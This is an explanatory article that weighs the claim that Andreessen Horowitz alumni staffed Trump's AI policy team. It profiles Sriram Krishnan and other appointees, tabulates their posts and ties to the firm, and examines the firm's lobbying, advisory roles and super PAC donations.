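# Did Andreessen Horowitz alumni staff Trump's AI policy team?

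## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

The claim is that people who once worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a California venture capital firm, filled the White House team that writes artificial intelligence (AI) policy for Donald Trump's second administration. Some people mean only that a couple of the firm's former partners took government jobs, while others mean that the firm staffs the administration, has influence with the president and gets the rules it asks for.

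Both forms of the claim are based on appointments Trump announced on 22 December 2024, when he was president-elect. He named Sriram Krishnan senior policy adviser on AI. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a senior member who chooses investments and usually shares in the profits. Trump also picked Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner, to run the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency.

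### The firm and its founders' turn to Trump

Marc Andreessen, who had co-founded the browser company Netscape, and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz in 2009. Most people call it a16z, for the sixteen letters between the first and last of its name. A venture capital firm uses outside investors' money to buy stakes in young private companies, and makes its return when one of them lists on a stock exchange or a bigger company buys it. Most of the stakes fail or do little, and a few very large winners make up for the rest. A rule that lowers the value of a whole industry therefore matters a great deal to a firm with many stakes in it.

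Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is enormous for a venture capital firm. Sophia and Hu reported for Reuters in January 2026 that it managed over $90 billion in assets. That month it raised about another $15 billion, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of the $66.1 billion that all US venture firms raised for new funds in 2025.

Much of the portfolio is in AI. *The Power Brokers*, an essay on a16z's own site, lists the firm as an investor in ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX and Databricks. It also credits a16z's portfolio with 44% of the value of all AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. That figure appears to include the full value of every company in which a16z holds a stake, and the stakes themselves are worth far less. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels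 Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round* (2026) lists a16z as one of several co-leads of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which valued the company at $852 billion. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of the $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), which leaves about $12 billion for a16z and all the other investors. In August 2026 the firm added to its AI bets by announcing a $1.1 billion fund for chips, memory, networking and storage, described in a16z's *The Machine Age Fund*.

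The founders were not natural Trump supporters. According to Clark's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0*, Andreessen had endorsed every Democratic nominee from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, though he backed the Republican Carly Fiorina early in the 2016 race. On 16 July 2024, in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' technology policies and endorsed Trump. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) quotes this statement and Horowitz's apology to his mother.

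The founders' motives are disputed. They cited the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI, and its tax plans. The technology writer Mike Masnick doubts these reasons. His Techdirt article, *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), quotes at length from the podcast in which the founders complain that they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but never Biden, and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen meeting requests. Trump had just given them a three-hour dinner at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. Masnick concludes that they wanted access all along, and adds that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. The quotations support the first point, at least as part of the motive, but they are weaker evidence for the second. Andreessen says that they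 went over the platform's promise to repeal Biden's AI executive order and "confirmed" it with Trump, which falls well short of writing it.

In October 2024, after Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, Horowitz planned to donate to her campaign, though Fortune (2024) reported that the firm's own position would not change.

### The Little Tech Agenda

Eleven days before the podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published *The Little Tech Agenda*, setting out the programme they would cite when endorsing Trump. "Little Tech" is their term for technology startups, as opposed to the "Big Tech" incumbents. They argue that startups drive American technology, which underpins the country's economy and military. A startup's only advantage is that it begins from scratch, while incumbents have the brands, customers and cash. Once dominant, a company also turns to politics to seek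 "regulatory capture", by which they mean rules that protect existing companies and are too expensive for newcomers to meet. They say this leads to monopoly, then low productivity growth, and then a bitter politics in which one group gains only at another's expense.

They then criticize the government of the day. Regulators, they write, had used investigations and threats to hobble blockchain companies and were preparing to do the same to AI. They also complain that officials pressed banks to cut off startups the officials disliked, that big companies were blocked from buying startups, and that defence and intelligence agencies bought from incumbents. In their view, a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains (increases in the value of assets that the owner has not yet sold) would kill both startups and venture capital. The things they want include nuclear power, automated factories, new weapons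 makers and more high-skilled immigration. They say surprisingly little about AI, with only the warning about regulators and passing mentions under manufacturing and defence. The firm made its specific AI proposals elsewhere.

The founders sort politicians into supporters of Little Tech, opponents, and people in the middle who have concerns. They pledge to back the supporters with the firm's money and effort, oppose the opponents and work with the rest, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

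Critics first attacked the agenda's name. Within a week Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, called the document "a VC wish list". Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, argued that a16z opposes Big Tech only where it competes with a16z's portfolio companies, and is delighted when Big Tech buys one of them. The agenda's own text supports his argument, because it objects when regulators stop incumbents from buying startups. An investor waiting to be paid has far more reason to object to that than a founder who simply wants to fight an incumbent.

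The other half of the objection is that Andreessen has sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, since June 2008, according to Meta's *Leadership and Governance* page. Masnick thinks this alone makes the "little tech" label unconvincing. The seat is also awkward for business reasons. Fortune (2023) pointed out that a16z had joined large investment rounds in OpenAI and the French AI developer Mistral while Andreessen was on the board of Meta, which had its own AI ambitions.

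The founders have a partial answer, since their definition sets no limit on size and they name SpaceX and Tesla as examples of what a startup can become. But the case for sparing startups from regulation is that they are too small to cope with it, which is hard to say of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion. The label fits the firm's newest investments much better than its most valuable ones. A policy could therefore please a16z without helping small companies, so it would be a mistake to treat a16z's approval as evidence that a policy helps them.

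### How the claim grew

Reporters had noticed venture capitalists' growing ties to Trump before Krishnan's name came up. Earlier in December 2024, Mascarenhas wrote in *The Tech Insiders Who Could Join Trump’s Orbit* that more venture capitalists were joining the administration and predicted that others would follow. Pringle (2024) covered Andreessen's work on the transition in *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*, and Bloomberg Law's *Who’s Who in Trump’s New Silicon Valley Entourage* (2024) reported that he was advising Trump while "keeping his day job".

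The first reports on the two appointments made modest claims about a16z. A CNBC story, which ran as NBC Miami's *Silicon Valley's White House influence grows*, described Kupor and Krishnan as "high-profile leaders" at a16z. It listed them with a co-founder of PayPal, a manager from the data company Scale AI and a former Uber executive, all of whom Trump had also just chosen. The story was about Silicon Valley's influence, and a16z was one of several employers in it. Sraders and Lewin (2024), in *Former A16z investor Sriram Krishnan given new role in Trump’s government*, also used the firm's name to identify Krishnan.

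The loudest objection to Krishnan that month came from Trump's own supporters and was about immigration, not a16z. Krishnan, who was born in India and became a US citizen in 2016, had argued for raising the limits on how many green cards (permanent residence permits) can go to people from any one country. Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* described how the backlash to those views quickly turned openly racist. Some of his attackers also attributed opinions to him on H-1B visas, the temporary permits for skilled workers, though he had not commented specifically on them. The row grew when Vivek Ramaswamy, then co-leading Trump's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), posted a complaint about mediocrity in American culture.

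The dispute overlaps somewhat with the firm's agenda, since the founders had asked for more high-skilled immigration. But Krishnan's critics objected to his opinions and, in the ugliest cases, his origins. Axios also reported that he had announced his departure from a16z in November, before Trump offered him a job. The firm could still have helped him, but the timing weakens the simplest version of the story, that a16z sent one of its partners to Washington.

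The claims grew stronger in January 2025. Clark, writing on the 2nd for the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, advised readers to study the Little Tech Agenda to learn how Trump would govern, and said that Andreessen, Elon Musk and David Sacks had in effect taken over much of the job placement. Sacks, who founded a different venture firm, Craft Ventures, was Trump's choice for AI and crypto "czar". A day later Axios' *Silicon Valley is coming to Washington D.C.* suggested that Kupor might prove the most powerful of the new arrivals and predicted "an access administration for Silicon Valley". Axios expected all venture capitalists to benefit, whatever their politics, which is quite different from claiming that one firm was in control.

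The first large number came from the Washington Post article *Elon Musk isn’t the only tech leader*, in which Zakrzewski and Alemany counted at least ten picks for key posts with professional ties to Andreessen, Musk or the investor Peter Thiel. The figure is easy to misuse because it pools three men's networks and covers the Pentagon and the health department as well as the White House. The reporters place only Kupor and Krishnan at a16z. The more sinister claim that these appointees "have their marching orders" also comes from this article. The reporters attribute it to one unnamed person and do not say whose orders or what they were.

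The phrase closest to the current claim appeared on 21 January, the day after the inauguration, in *The cast of tech characters who will be key* (Garfinkle, 2025). "I do think this is the Andreessen Horowitz White House in some ways," Garfinkle wrote in Fortune's newsletter on deals. She cited two former partners, Krishnan and Kupor, and reports that Andreessen was helping to find staff. She added that perhaps nobody's influence was clearer than Thiel's, because his former chief of staff, Michael Kratsios, was to head the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where Krishnan would work. People who repeat the phrase without "in some ways" and without mentioning Thiel are making a claim she did not make.

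Three weeks later The Information, a technology news site, made the claim with much less hedging. Julia Black introduced its org chart of the technology figures around Trump by writing that "you could practically call this the Andreessen Horowitz administration". The chart showed more than two dozen people, four of whom were current or former a16z partners. That may well be more than any other venture firm had, but it is less than a sixth of the chart. Black's introduction names two of the four, Andreessen (as an adviser to DOGE) and Kupor. Krishnan also fits the description.

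Garfinkle counted two people and Black counted four, but they used different criteria, so the higher number doesn't by itself show growth. Garfinkle counted former partners with appointments. Black also included current partners and informal roles, and so counted Andreessen, who had never left the firm and described himself as an unpaid volunteer. Neither of the two people she names had a job writing AI policy.

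A year later, critics of the industry had made the appointments part of a wider case. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey of the firm's investments for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Johnston (2026) wrote that a16z "saw former partners take key government roles", but did not say how many. In the same sentence, he also charged that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. By August 2026, Krishnan had left his post, and Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) included an individual profile of him that listed the a16z founders' campaign donations.

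### Three different claims

As Johnston's sentence shows, the short version now combines three claims. Any of them could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The staffing claim is that a16z alumni filled the AI policy team. Alumni are former partners, employees and fellows, which excludes Andreessen and the founders of companies a16z has funded. The team is the White House officials whose main job was to write or coordinate AI policy, which excludes Kupor. The claim can be checked against names, posts and dates, but even a long list of alumni would not show whose side they were on. For example, John O'Farrell, the first general partner a16z hired, attacks his old partners in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (2026) for spending heavily against politicians who want strict AI rules.

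The access claim is that the firm could reach Trump and his staff in a way that others could not. This could be true even if no alumni worked in government. Andreessen dined with Trump months before Krishnan had a government job to take, and could have kept advising Trump if Krishnan had stayed in venture capital. Evidence for the claim would be meetings, money, lobbying and advice on appointments. It is useful to compare the firm's access with that of Musk, Thiel and the large technology companies, who had their own ways of reaching Trump and his staff.

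The policy claim is that a16z got what it wanted. Testing it requires comparing the firm's requests with what the government did, including where the two differed. Even a match wouldn't show that the firm caused the policy. Trump's platform had already promised to revoke Biden's AI order when Sacks, who had never been a partner at a16z, was telling investors at Mar-a-Lago in December 2024 that Trump would do it.

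## Which members of the AI policy team had worked at a16z?

Krishnan is the only known member of the AI policy team who had worked at a16z. He was also one of the team's most influential members, so his appointment mattered more than the number of alumni suggests. Most of the other people critics mention either did a different kind of job or never worked for the firm.

### Sriram Krishnan

Krishnan spent much longer building products at large technology companies than investing. He joined Microsoft in 2007 and worked on Windows Azure, its cloud computing service. He then built advertising products at Facebook and Snap. At Twitter he led the teams behind the home timeline and search, according to American Kahani's *Trump Appoints Internet Entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as Senior Policy Advisor*.

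Krishnan became a general partner at a16z in February 2021, on a team that invested in social media. In 2022 he also helped Musk at Twitter just after Musk bought the company. a16z had invested $400 million in the purchase. In 2023 he moved to London to run the firm's first office outside the United States. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, gives the office's focus as AI and crypto, while the Revolving Door Project mentions only blockchain and crypto firms. In either case, he built less of a record in AI at a16z than one might expect from his next title.

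Krishnan announced in November 2024 that he was leaving a16z. Accounts differ on whether he left then or at the end of the year, but he was gone before he started at the White House on 20 January 2025. Trump had announced on 22 December that Krishnan would join OSTP, where he would "help shape and coordinate AI policy across Government" and work closely with Sacks. In 2026 he moved to the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House body that coordinates economic policy.

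Krishnan later said that Sacks had recruited him, according to the Revolving Door Project. Musk was another useful friend, and Garfinkle called Krishnan his "confidant". Neither Sacks nor Musk worked for a16z. Andreessen was advising Trump's transition on staffing at the time and could well have recommended Krishnan, but in the only account from Krishnan himself, he credits Sacks.

It's harder to say how much of the policy he wrote. The Revolving Door Project credits him with helping to draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025, a later framework for Congress, and the executive order against state AI laws. The Milken biography calls him "a key architect" of the Action Plan, though speakers often supply such biographies themselves. Dean Ball, then a senior adviser at OSTP, gives a more detailed account in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. OSTP was assigned to lead the work within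 days of the inauguration, and Ball "personally held the pen" for most of the process. This gave Ball real power, because whoever held the pen decided between agencies that wanted different wording.

By late April 2025, Ball had a draft that was about three-quarters finished, and then spent two and a half months going through it with the agencies, each of which saw mainly the passages that concerned it. An architect can set the direction of a document that someone else drafts, so both descriptions may be right. But describing the Action Plan as the work of a former a16z partner leaves out Ball, who did most of the writing.

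Krishnan also joined US delegations to AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026. The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported that in May 2026 he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the government examine new models before release, with a 30-day review window.

Krishnan's finances are mostly unknown. The Office of Government Ethics lists two certificates of divestiture for him from 2025. Officials can get these certificates when they have to sell assets that might conflict with their duties. Under the standard terms, which appear in a certificate that Swartz (2025) signed for another official, they can defer capital gains tax if they move the proceeds into US government debt or diversified funds within 60 days. The office's index doesn't name the assets, and a search for Krishnan's full disclosure form found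 nothing, so it is unknown whether he kept an interest in a16z's funds. It would not be very surprising if he did, since Kupor kept stakes in dozens of them.

Krishnan announced his departure on 6 June 2026, and his last day was 30 June. He gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He planned to start his own institution and keep advising the White House from outside, so his influence didn't necessarily end with his job.

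### The rest of the team

Krishnan's colleague Sacks came from Craft Ventures. Another colleague, Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had been a managing director at Scale AI from March 2021 to January 2025, according to ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*. Before that he was Thiel's chief of staff, then chief technology officer in Trump's first White House and a senior research official at the Pentagon.

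Lynne Parker, a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee, returned to OSTP to help with the transition. She had served there under both Trump and Biden, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. She became principal deputy director and later retired. Ethan Klein, the associate director for technology, came from research at MIT and Stanford. Ball had worked at think tanks and universities, and he left soon after the Action Plan came out.

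Ryan Baasch, a lawyer, is the main member of the team at the NEC. Baasch's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) lists three jobs in the office of the Texas attorney general, the last ending in January 2025, and a year advising an AI startup, Legal Tools & Technologies. Baasch gave up restricted stock in the startup. The form lists no job at a16z and no interest in its funds, but it goes back only to October 2021.

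Thiel's circle seems to stand out more than any other investor's. Kratsios had worked directly for him, and Sacks belongs to the "PayPal mafia", the group of early PayPal people that also includes Thiel and Musk. Kratsios and Sacks held the most senior posts on the team, and the a16z alumnus worked under them.

### Who took over in 2026

Sacks stepped down in the spring of 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an outside advisory body. In June, with Krishnan about to follow, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described control passing to a wider group. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just put export controls on the AI company Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become a contact for businesses worried about AI's effect on security, and was clashing with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director,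 over how to respond. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who had rarely dealt with AI day to day, was now involved too.

Most of these people had jobs that covered much more than AI policy. Baasch, whom Axios described as carrying the torch for Sacks and Krishnan, came closest to being a successor. Baasch had worked with both on preemption, the use of federal power to override state AI laws. A policy that a16z liked could therefore continue after the team's only a16z alumnus left.

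In September Trump promised a new czar, and in early October the job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Clayton would lead a task force with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which puts its deadline in late January 2027. *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (欧, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists Wiles, Bessent, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the task force's members. Vance used to work in venture capital, but at Thiel's Mithril Capital and Steve Case's Revolution.

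Clayton's title may exaggerate how much changed. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published after Wiles left her post, calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months, a period that seems to overlap with Clayton's first weeks in the role. It is unclear who has had the most say since Wiles left, but none of the officials named in these reports is known to have worked at a16z.

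### The other names offered as evidence

Kupor has the strongest tie to a16z of anyone in the administration. He was the founders' first hire, in 2009, and stayed for about 16 years. But he directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which does not write AI policy.

Kupor's investments are a more serious concern than his job description. *Trump appointee Scott Kupor resigns from some a16z funds, boards* (Mathews, 2025) describes the ethics letter he wrote before his confirmation. He had given up his managing seat in 32 a16z funds and would leave the boards of several portfolio companies, including Foursquare and Formation Bio, which uses AI to develop drugs. He also agreed to sell shares in Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, and to forfeit any carried interest (a share of a fund's profits) that had not yet vested. But he would stay a passive investor in 38 other a16z funds. He can't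 direct those funds but still gains when their companies do well, which is a reason to watch for conflicts of interest at OPM.

A second a16z investor, James D. Sullivan, followed him there. ProPublica's *James D. Sullivan* reproduces a financial disclosure showing that he was an investment partner at a16z from August 2019 to January 2025, then a senior adviser at OPM. The form lists interests in 14 funds under the firm's name, with value ranges that add up to between about $1.2 million and $2.7 million. Ithildin's *Andreessen Horowitz*, a page that maps the firm's connections, puts these interests at $100 million to $250 million, apparently because someone read thousands as millions.

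Peter Bowman-Davis is the hardest to classify. He was a Yale undergraduate on leave and a former a16z engineering fellow when he joined the Department of Health and Human Services in the spring of 2025. The department's directory listed him as a "senior advisor" in the secretary's office. Politico, relying on an unnamed source, reported that he was acting chief AI officer, but the Yale Daily News could not confirm it. The Revolving Door Project's July 2026 profile of Andreessen also gives him that title and says he joined OpenAI in March 2026.

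Yet HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, published in December 2025, names Clark Minor, the chief information officer, as acting chief AI officer. The most likely explanation is that Bowman-Davis held the title for some months in 2025 and Minor had taken over by December. The exact dates are unknown, and the only title the department itself gives Bowman-Davis is "senior advisor". Under the strategy, the acting chief AI officer assesses the department's own uses of AI, of which 271 were active or planned in fiscal year 2024. This is a form of AI policy, but it covers only one department, and Bowman-Davis did not work in the White House.

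Brian Quintenz never took office. He was a16z's head of crypto policy when Trump nominated him in February 2025 to chair the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The White House withdrew the nomination that September. Ithildin's dates for these events are correct, despite its mistake about Sullivan. Quintenz's confirmation would have put an a16z alumnus in charge of a regulator that matters a lot to crypto companies but much less to AI.

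The last two people, Greg Hogan and Sam Corcos, come from companies that a16z has funded but are not a16z alumni. Hogan was a vice president at comma.ai, a driver-assistance company. He was OPM's chief information officer from January to September 2025 and has run the government's Login.gov service since April 2026. Corcos, who went to the Treasury, co-founded Levels, a health company. a16z has funded so many companies that counting all their founders and executives as alumni would include a sizeable part of Silicon Valley.

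### How the definition changes the count

The table covers the named members of the AI policy team and the other people whom critics have linked to the firm.

| Person | Government post | Was the job AI policy? | Tie to a16z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior AI policy adviser, OSTP then NEC, to June 2026 | Yes | General partner, 2021–2024 |
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar, to spring 2026 | Yes | No known job there |
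| Dean Ball | Senior AI adviser, OSTP, 2025 | Yes | No known job there |
| Michael Kratsios | Director, OSTP | In large part | No known job there |
| Lynne Parker | Principal deputy director, OSTP, now retired | In part | No known job there |
| Ethan Klein | Associate director for technology, OSTP | In part | No known job there |
| Ryan Baasch | Economic policy aide, NEC | In large part | No known job there |
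| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; AI czar since October 2026 | In part | No known job there |
| Scott Kupor | Director, OPM | No | Managing partner; passive investor in 38 funds |
| James Sullivan | Senior adviser, OPM | No | Investment partner, 2019–2025 |
| Peter Bowman-Davis | Senior adviser, HHS; reportedly acting chief AI officer | For one department | Engineering fellow |
| Brian Quintenz | Nominee for CFTC chair; never took office | No | Head of crypto policy |
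| Greg Hogan | Chief information officer, OPM; now runs Login.gov | No | Worked at a portfolio company |
| Sam Corcos | Treasury official | No | Co-founded a portfolio company |

Seven of the people in the table worked on AI policy in the White House before July 2026, and one of them, Krishnan, had worked at a16z. If the team means only those with AI in their titles (Krishnan, Sacks and Ball), he was one of three. Since he left, the team has had no a16z alumni under either definition.

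These fractions are rough. OSTP had perhaps 25 or 30 staff when Ball left, and most of them never appear in news reports, so they could include another alumnus. That seems unlikely, because the Revolving Door Project set out to list Andreessen's allies in the administration and named nobody in the White House besides Krishnan. A headcount also gives every member the same weight, which is a bigger problem. Axios called Sacks and Krishnan "key architects" of the administration's AI agenda, and one of two architects is a much larger share than one of seven staff.

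A broad count of alumni in any federal job includes Krishnan, Kupor, Sullivan and Bowman-Davis. The count rises from four to eight only by adding Quintenz, whose nomination failed; two men from portfolio companies who never worked at a16z itself; and Andreessen, who still runs the firm and has a seat on PCAST.

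## What influence did a16z have without its alumni?

Most of a16z's influence in Washington came from people who still worked for it. Marc Andreessen advised Trump in person, and White House officials often called the firm's chief lobbyist before anyone else outside the government. The firm and its founders also gave more than $100 million to political groups. None of this required a former partner in the White House, though having one there seems to have helped a little.

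### Andreessen's unpaid roles

Andreessen was talking to officials about AI well before Trump's return. Mollman (2023) reported that he was spending a lot of time in Washington that year and found that the same person would react very differently to AI once he brought up China.

Andreessen's access grew after the 2024 election, when he was dividing his time between Silicon Valley and Mar-a-Lago. Three people told Zakrzewski and Alemany that he was recruiting and interviewing candidates for jobs across the incoming administration. Only one person, who spoke regularly with Trump, said that Andreessen had also advised on posts at the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. But a month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) had reported that he and other technology leaders were in the transition's Florida offices, interviewing possible appointees for the Pentagon and other departments.

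An interviewer can suggest candidates and rule others out, which matters when a new administration has thousands of jobs to fill. Trump still had the final say on senior appointments, and the Senate had to confirm many of them. None of these reports names an AI official who owed the job to Andreessen.

He also looked for staff for DOGE without a formal role in it, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2024). DOGE didn't write AI policy, so this work is better evidence of his standing with Musk and Trump than of any influence over AI rules.

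In March 2026 Trump gave Andreessen a formal post on PCAST, which can make recommendations but can't issue rules. Members get regular contact with the president's advisers, including the co-chairs, Sacks and Kratsios. The Revolving Door Project argues that this lets Andreessen lobby for the industry without going through lobbyists. If so, other members have the same advantage. Fortune (2026) also lists Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Michael Dell as members, and Mark Zuckerberg has a seat. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) counted only one university scientist among the first members, compared with eight of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term. The council therefore favours technology executives as a group much more than it favours a16z.

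On 29 June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Andreessen and 14 others to the Defense Policy Board. The board advises Hegseth and his deputies on strategy and planning but doesn't award contracts. NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* describes its role as making recommendations.

The seat raises a more direct conflict of interest than the PCAST seat does. a16z backs Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI, all of which have Pentagon contracts, according to Responsible Statecraft. Andreessen could make money for the firm by advising the Pentagon to buy more drones, even if he never named a company. At least eight of the board's 15 members have links to the defence industry, so he is not unusual. The appointment is legal, and The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* found no suggestion that he had done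 anything improper.

### The first outside call

a16z first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023, and at the start it worked mostly on crypto legislation and defence procurement. By February 2026 it was "regularly the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides considering moves that could affect companies' AI plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Its reporters, Birnbaum and Seddiq, heard this from current and former aides in both the White House and Congress.

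Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, takes these calls. He moved from government to a16z, the opposite direction from Krishnan and Kupor. According to Andreessen Horowitz's *Collin McCune*, he spent more than a decade on Capitol Hill and was deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* also lists jobs with two other House committees and a congressman. He therefore had his own contacts among Republicans in Congress years before any of his former colleagues joined the administration.

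Andreessen does some of this work himself. Punchbowl News' *Andreessen briefs Senate GOP* reported that he pitched Republican senators on AI and crypto policy at their weekly lunch. People close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that he often discussed technology policy with Trump by phone and kept in touch with Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff. He apparently avoids asking for things directly. He spent most of a two-hour dinner with two Republican senators in late 2025 talking about AI books and podcasts he liked.

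The strongest claim about the firm's power also comes from the Bloomberg story, in which one unnamed former White House official said that a16z had a veto over virtually every AI proposal. The Revolving Door Project repeated this in July 2026 and attributed it to the former official, but wrote that McCune had the "veto power". A reader could easily conclude that one lobbyist is known to have the power to stop policies, when the evidence is one person's judgement of the whole firm.

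Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that Trump and his advisers listen to business leaders but that only Trump can veto policy. McCune told them that Trump alone had made the administration's AI policy. Both replies are about who makes the final decision, which nobody seriously disputes. Neither reply addresses whether officials call McCune first or drop ideas he dislikes.

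Officials consult a16z early and the firm refuses to bargain, so it can probably stall a bill. It rejected proposals for significant new federal rules on AI developers when Microsoft and Amazon were willing to compromise, and it sometimes frustrated lobbyists from companies on its own side. But "veto" seems too strong without examples of officials abandoning plans because a16z objected.

### Lobbying and campaign money

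a16z spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq. The Revolving Door Project puts the total for 2023 to 2025 at $6.24 million. These figures imply that the firm spent about $1.8 million in 2024 and a little under $1 million in 2023. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $660,000, somewhat less than its quarterly average for 2025.

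The Revolving Door Project separately lists about $1.8 million in payments to outside lobbying firms over the same three years. Organizations with their own lobbyists normally include these payments in their reported totals, so adding the two figures would probably count the money twice. Not all of the money went toward AI, since filings compiled by Congress.wiki show that the firm also lobbies on banking rules, crypto regulation and tax.

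These are large sums for a venture capital firm, but Meta and Amazon each spend several times as much, so lobbying money alone can't explain why officials call McCune first.

The firm spent far more on elections. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, but it can't give them money or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025).

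Published totals for a16z's gifts to Leading the Future differ, mostly because the same money appears under different names. The group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025, filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows one $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management on 22 August and attributes half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the following quarter shows a second $25 million payment, on 11 February, divided the same way. So the firm and its founders had given a combined $50 million by the end of March 2026.

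Published accounts make it easy to count the same donations twice. NOTUS listed the firm as a donor and also wrote that each founder "personally gave $12.5 million". The Revolving Door Project lists $25 million from Andreessen and $50 million from a16z, as if they were separate gifts. Adding those two figures gives $75 million, and adding another $25 million for Horowitz would bring the total to $100 million.

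Even at the correct figure of $50 million, a16z was by far the largest donor to Leading the Future. It gave two-thirds of all contributions to the super PAC up to that point, and almost all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. In April 2026, the super PAC announced a much higher total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but that includes money raised by its affiliated groups and may include pledges.

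The gifts most likely to win goodwill in the White House were smaller. In the 2024 campaign, Andreessen gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a super PAC supporting Trump, and about $845,000 to a joint fund for Trump and the Republican Party, according to the Revolving Door Project. Birnbaum and Seddiq put his donations to Trump's campaign that year at only $2.5 million, perhaps because they counted fewer of them. After the election, the firm and its founders gave $12 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's own super PAC, according to a May 2026 New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams.

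Common Dreams puts their total political spending for the 2026 midterm elections at $115 million. Of that, $47.5 million went to the crypto super PAC Fairshake, so not all of the total is AI money.

It isn't clear that the AI spending achieved much at the polls. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Public anger about data centres and jobs had made their support a liability. These totals don't measure a16z's spending alone, because they include Public First, a rival network that wants tighter rules and counts Anthropic's chief executive among its donors. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the super PACs' biggest general election bet then lost,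 as did most of the Republicans they backed.

A super PAC can also influence politicians it never targets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI safety group, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that everyone he spoke to knew $100 million could be used against them. That threat was probably more frightening in February than after the November results.

### What the alumni added

The best evidence that alumni helped a16z is again in the Bloomberg story. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that a16z's reputation for being close to Sacks and Krishnan made congressional aides more willing to deal with its lobbyists. The aides may have assumed that the White House would also accept any agreement they reached with McCune.

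Sacks had never worked at a16z, but he met frequently with its government affairs team. The firm needed powerful officials who were known to be friendly, and having employed one years earlier was only one way to get them. On the firm's policy podcast, McCune credited progress on AI policy to Trump and his team, naming Kratsios, Sacks and "Sriram, our former colleague".

State politics is a useful comparison because alumni in Trump's White House are little help with a Democratic governor. The Revolving Door Project notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed two AI bills that a16z had lobbied against. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an AI safety law that legislators had narrowed considerably after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others. Other companies also opposed these bills, so a16z wasn't solely responsible for the results, but it evidently didn't need alumni in office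 to get outcomes it had lobbied for.

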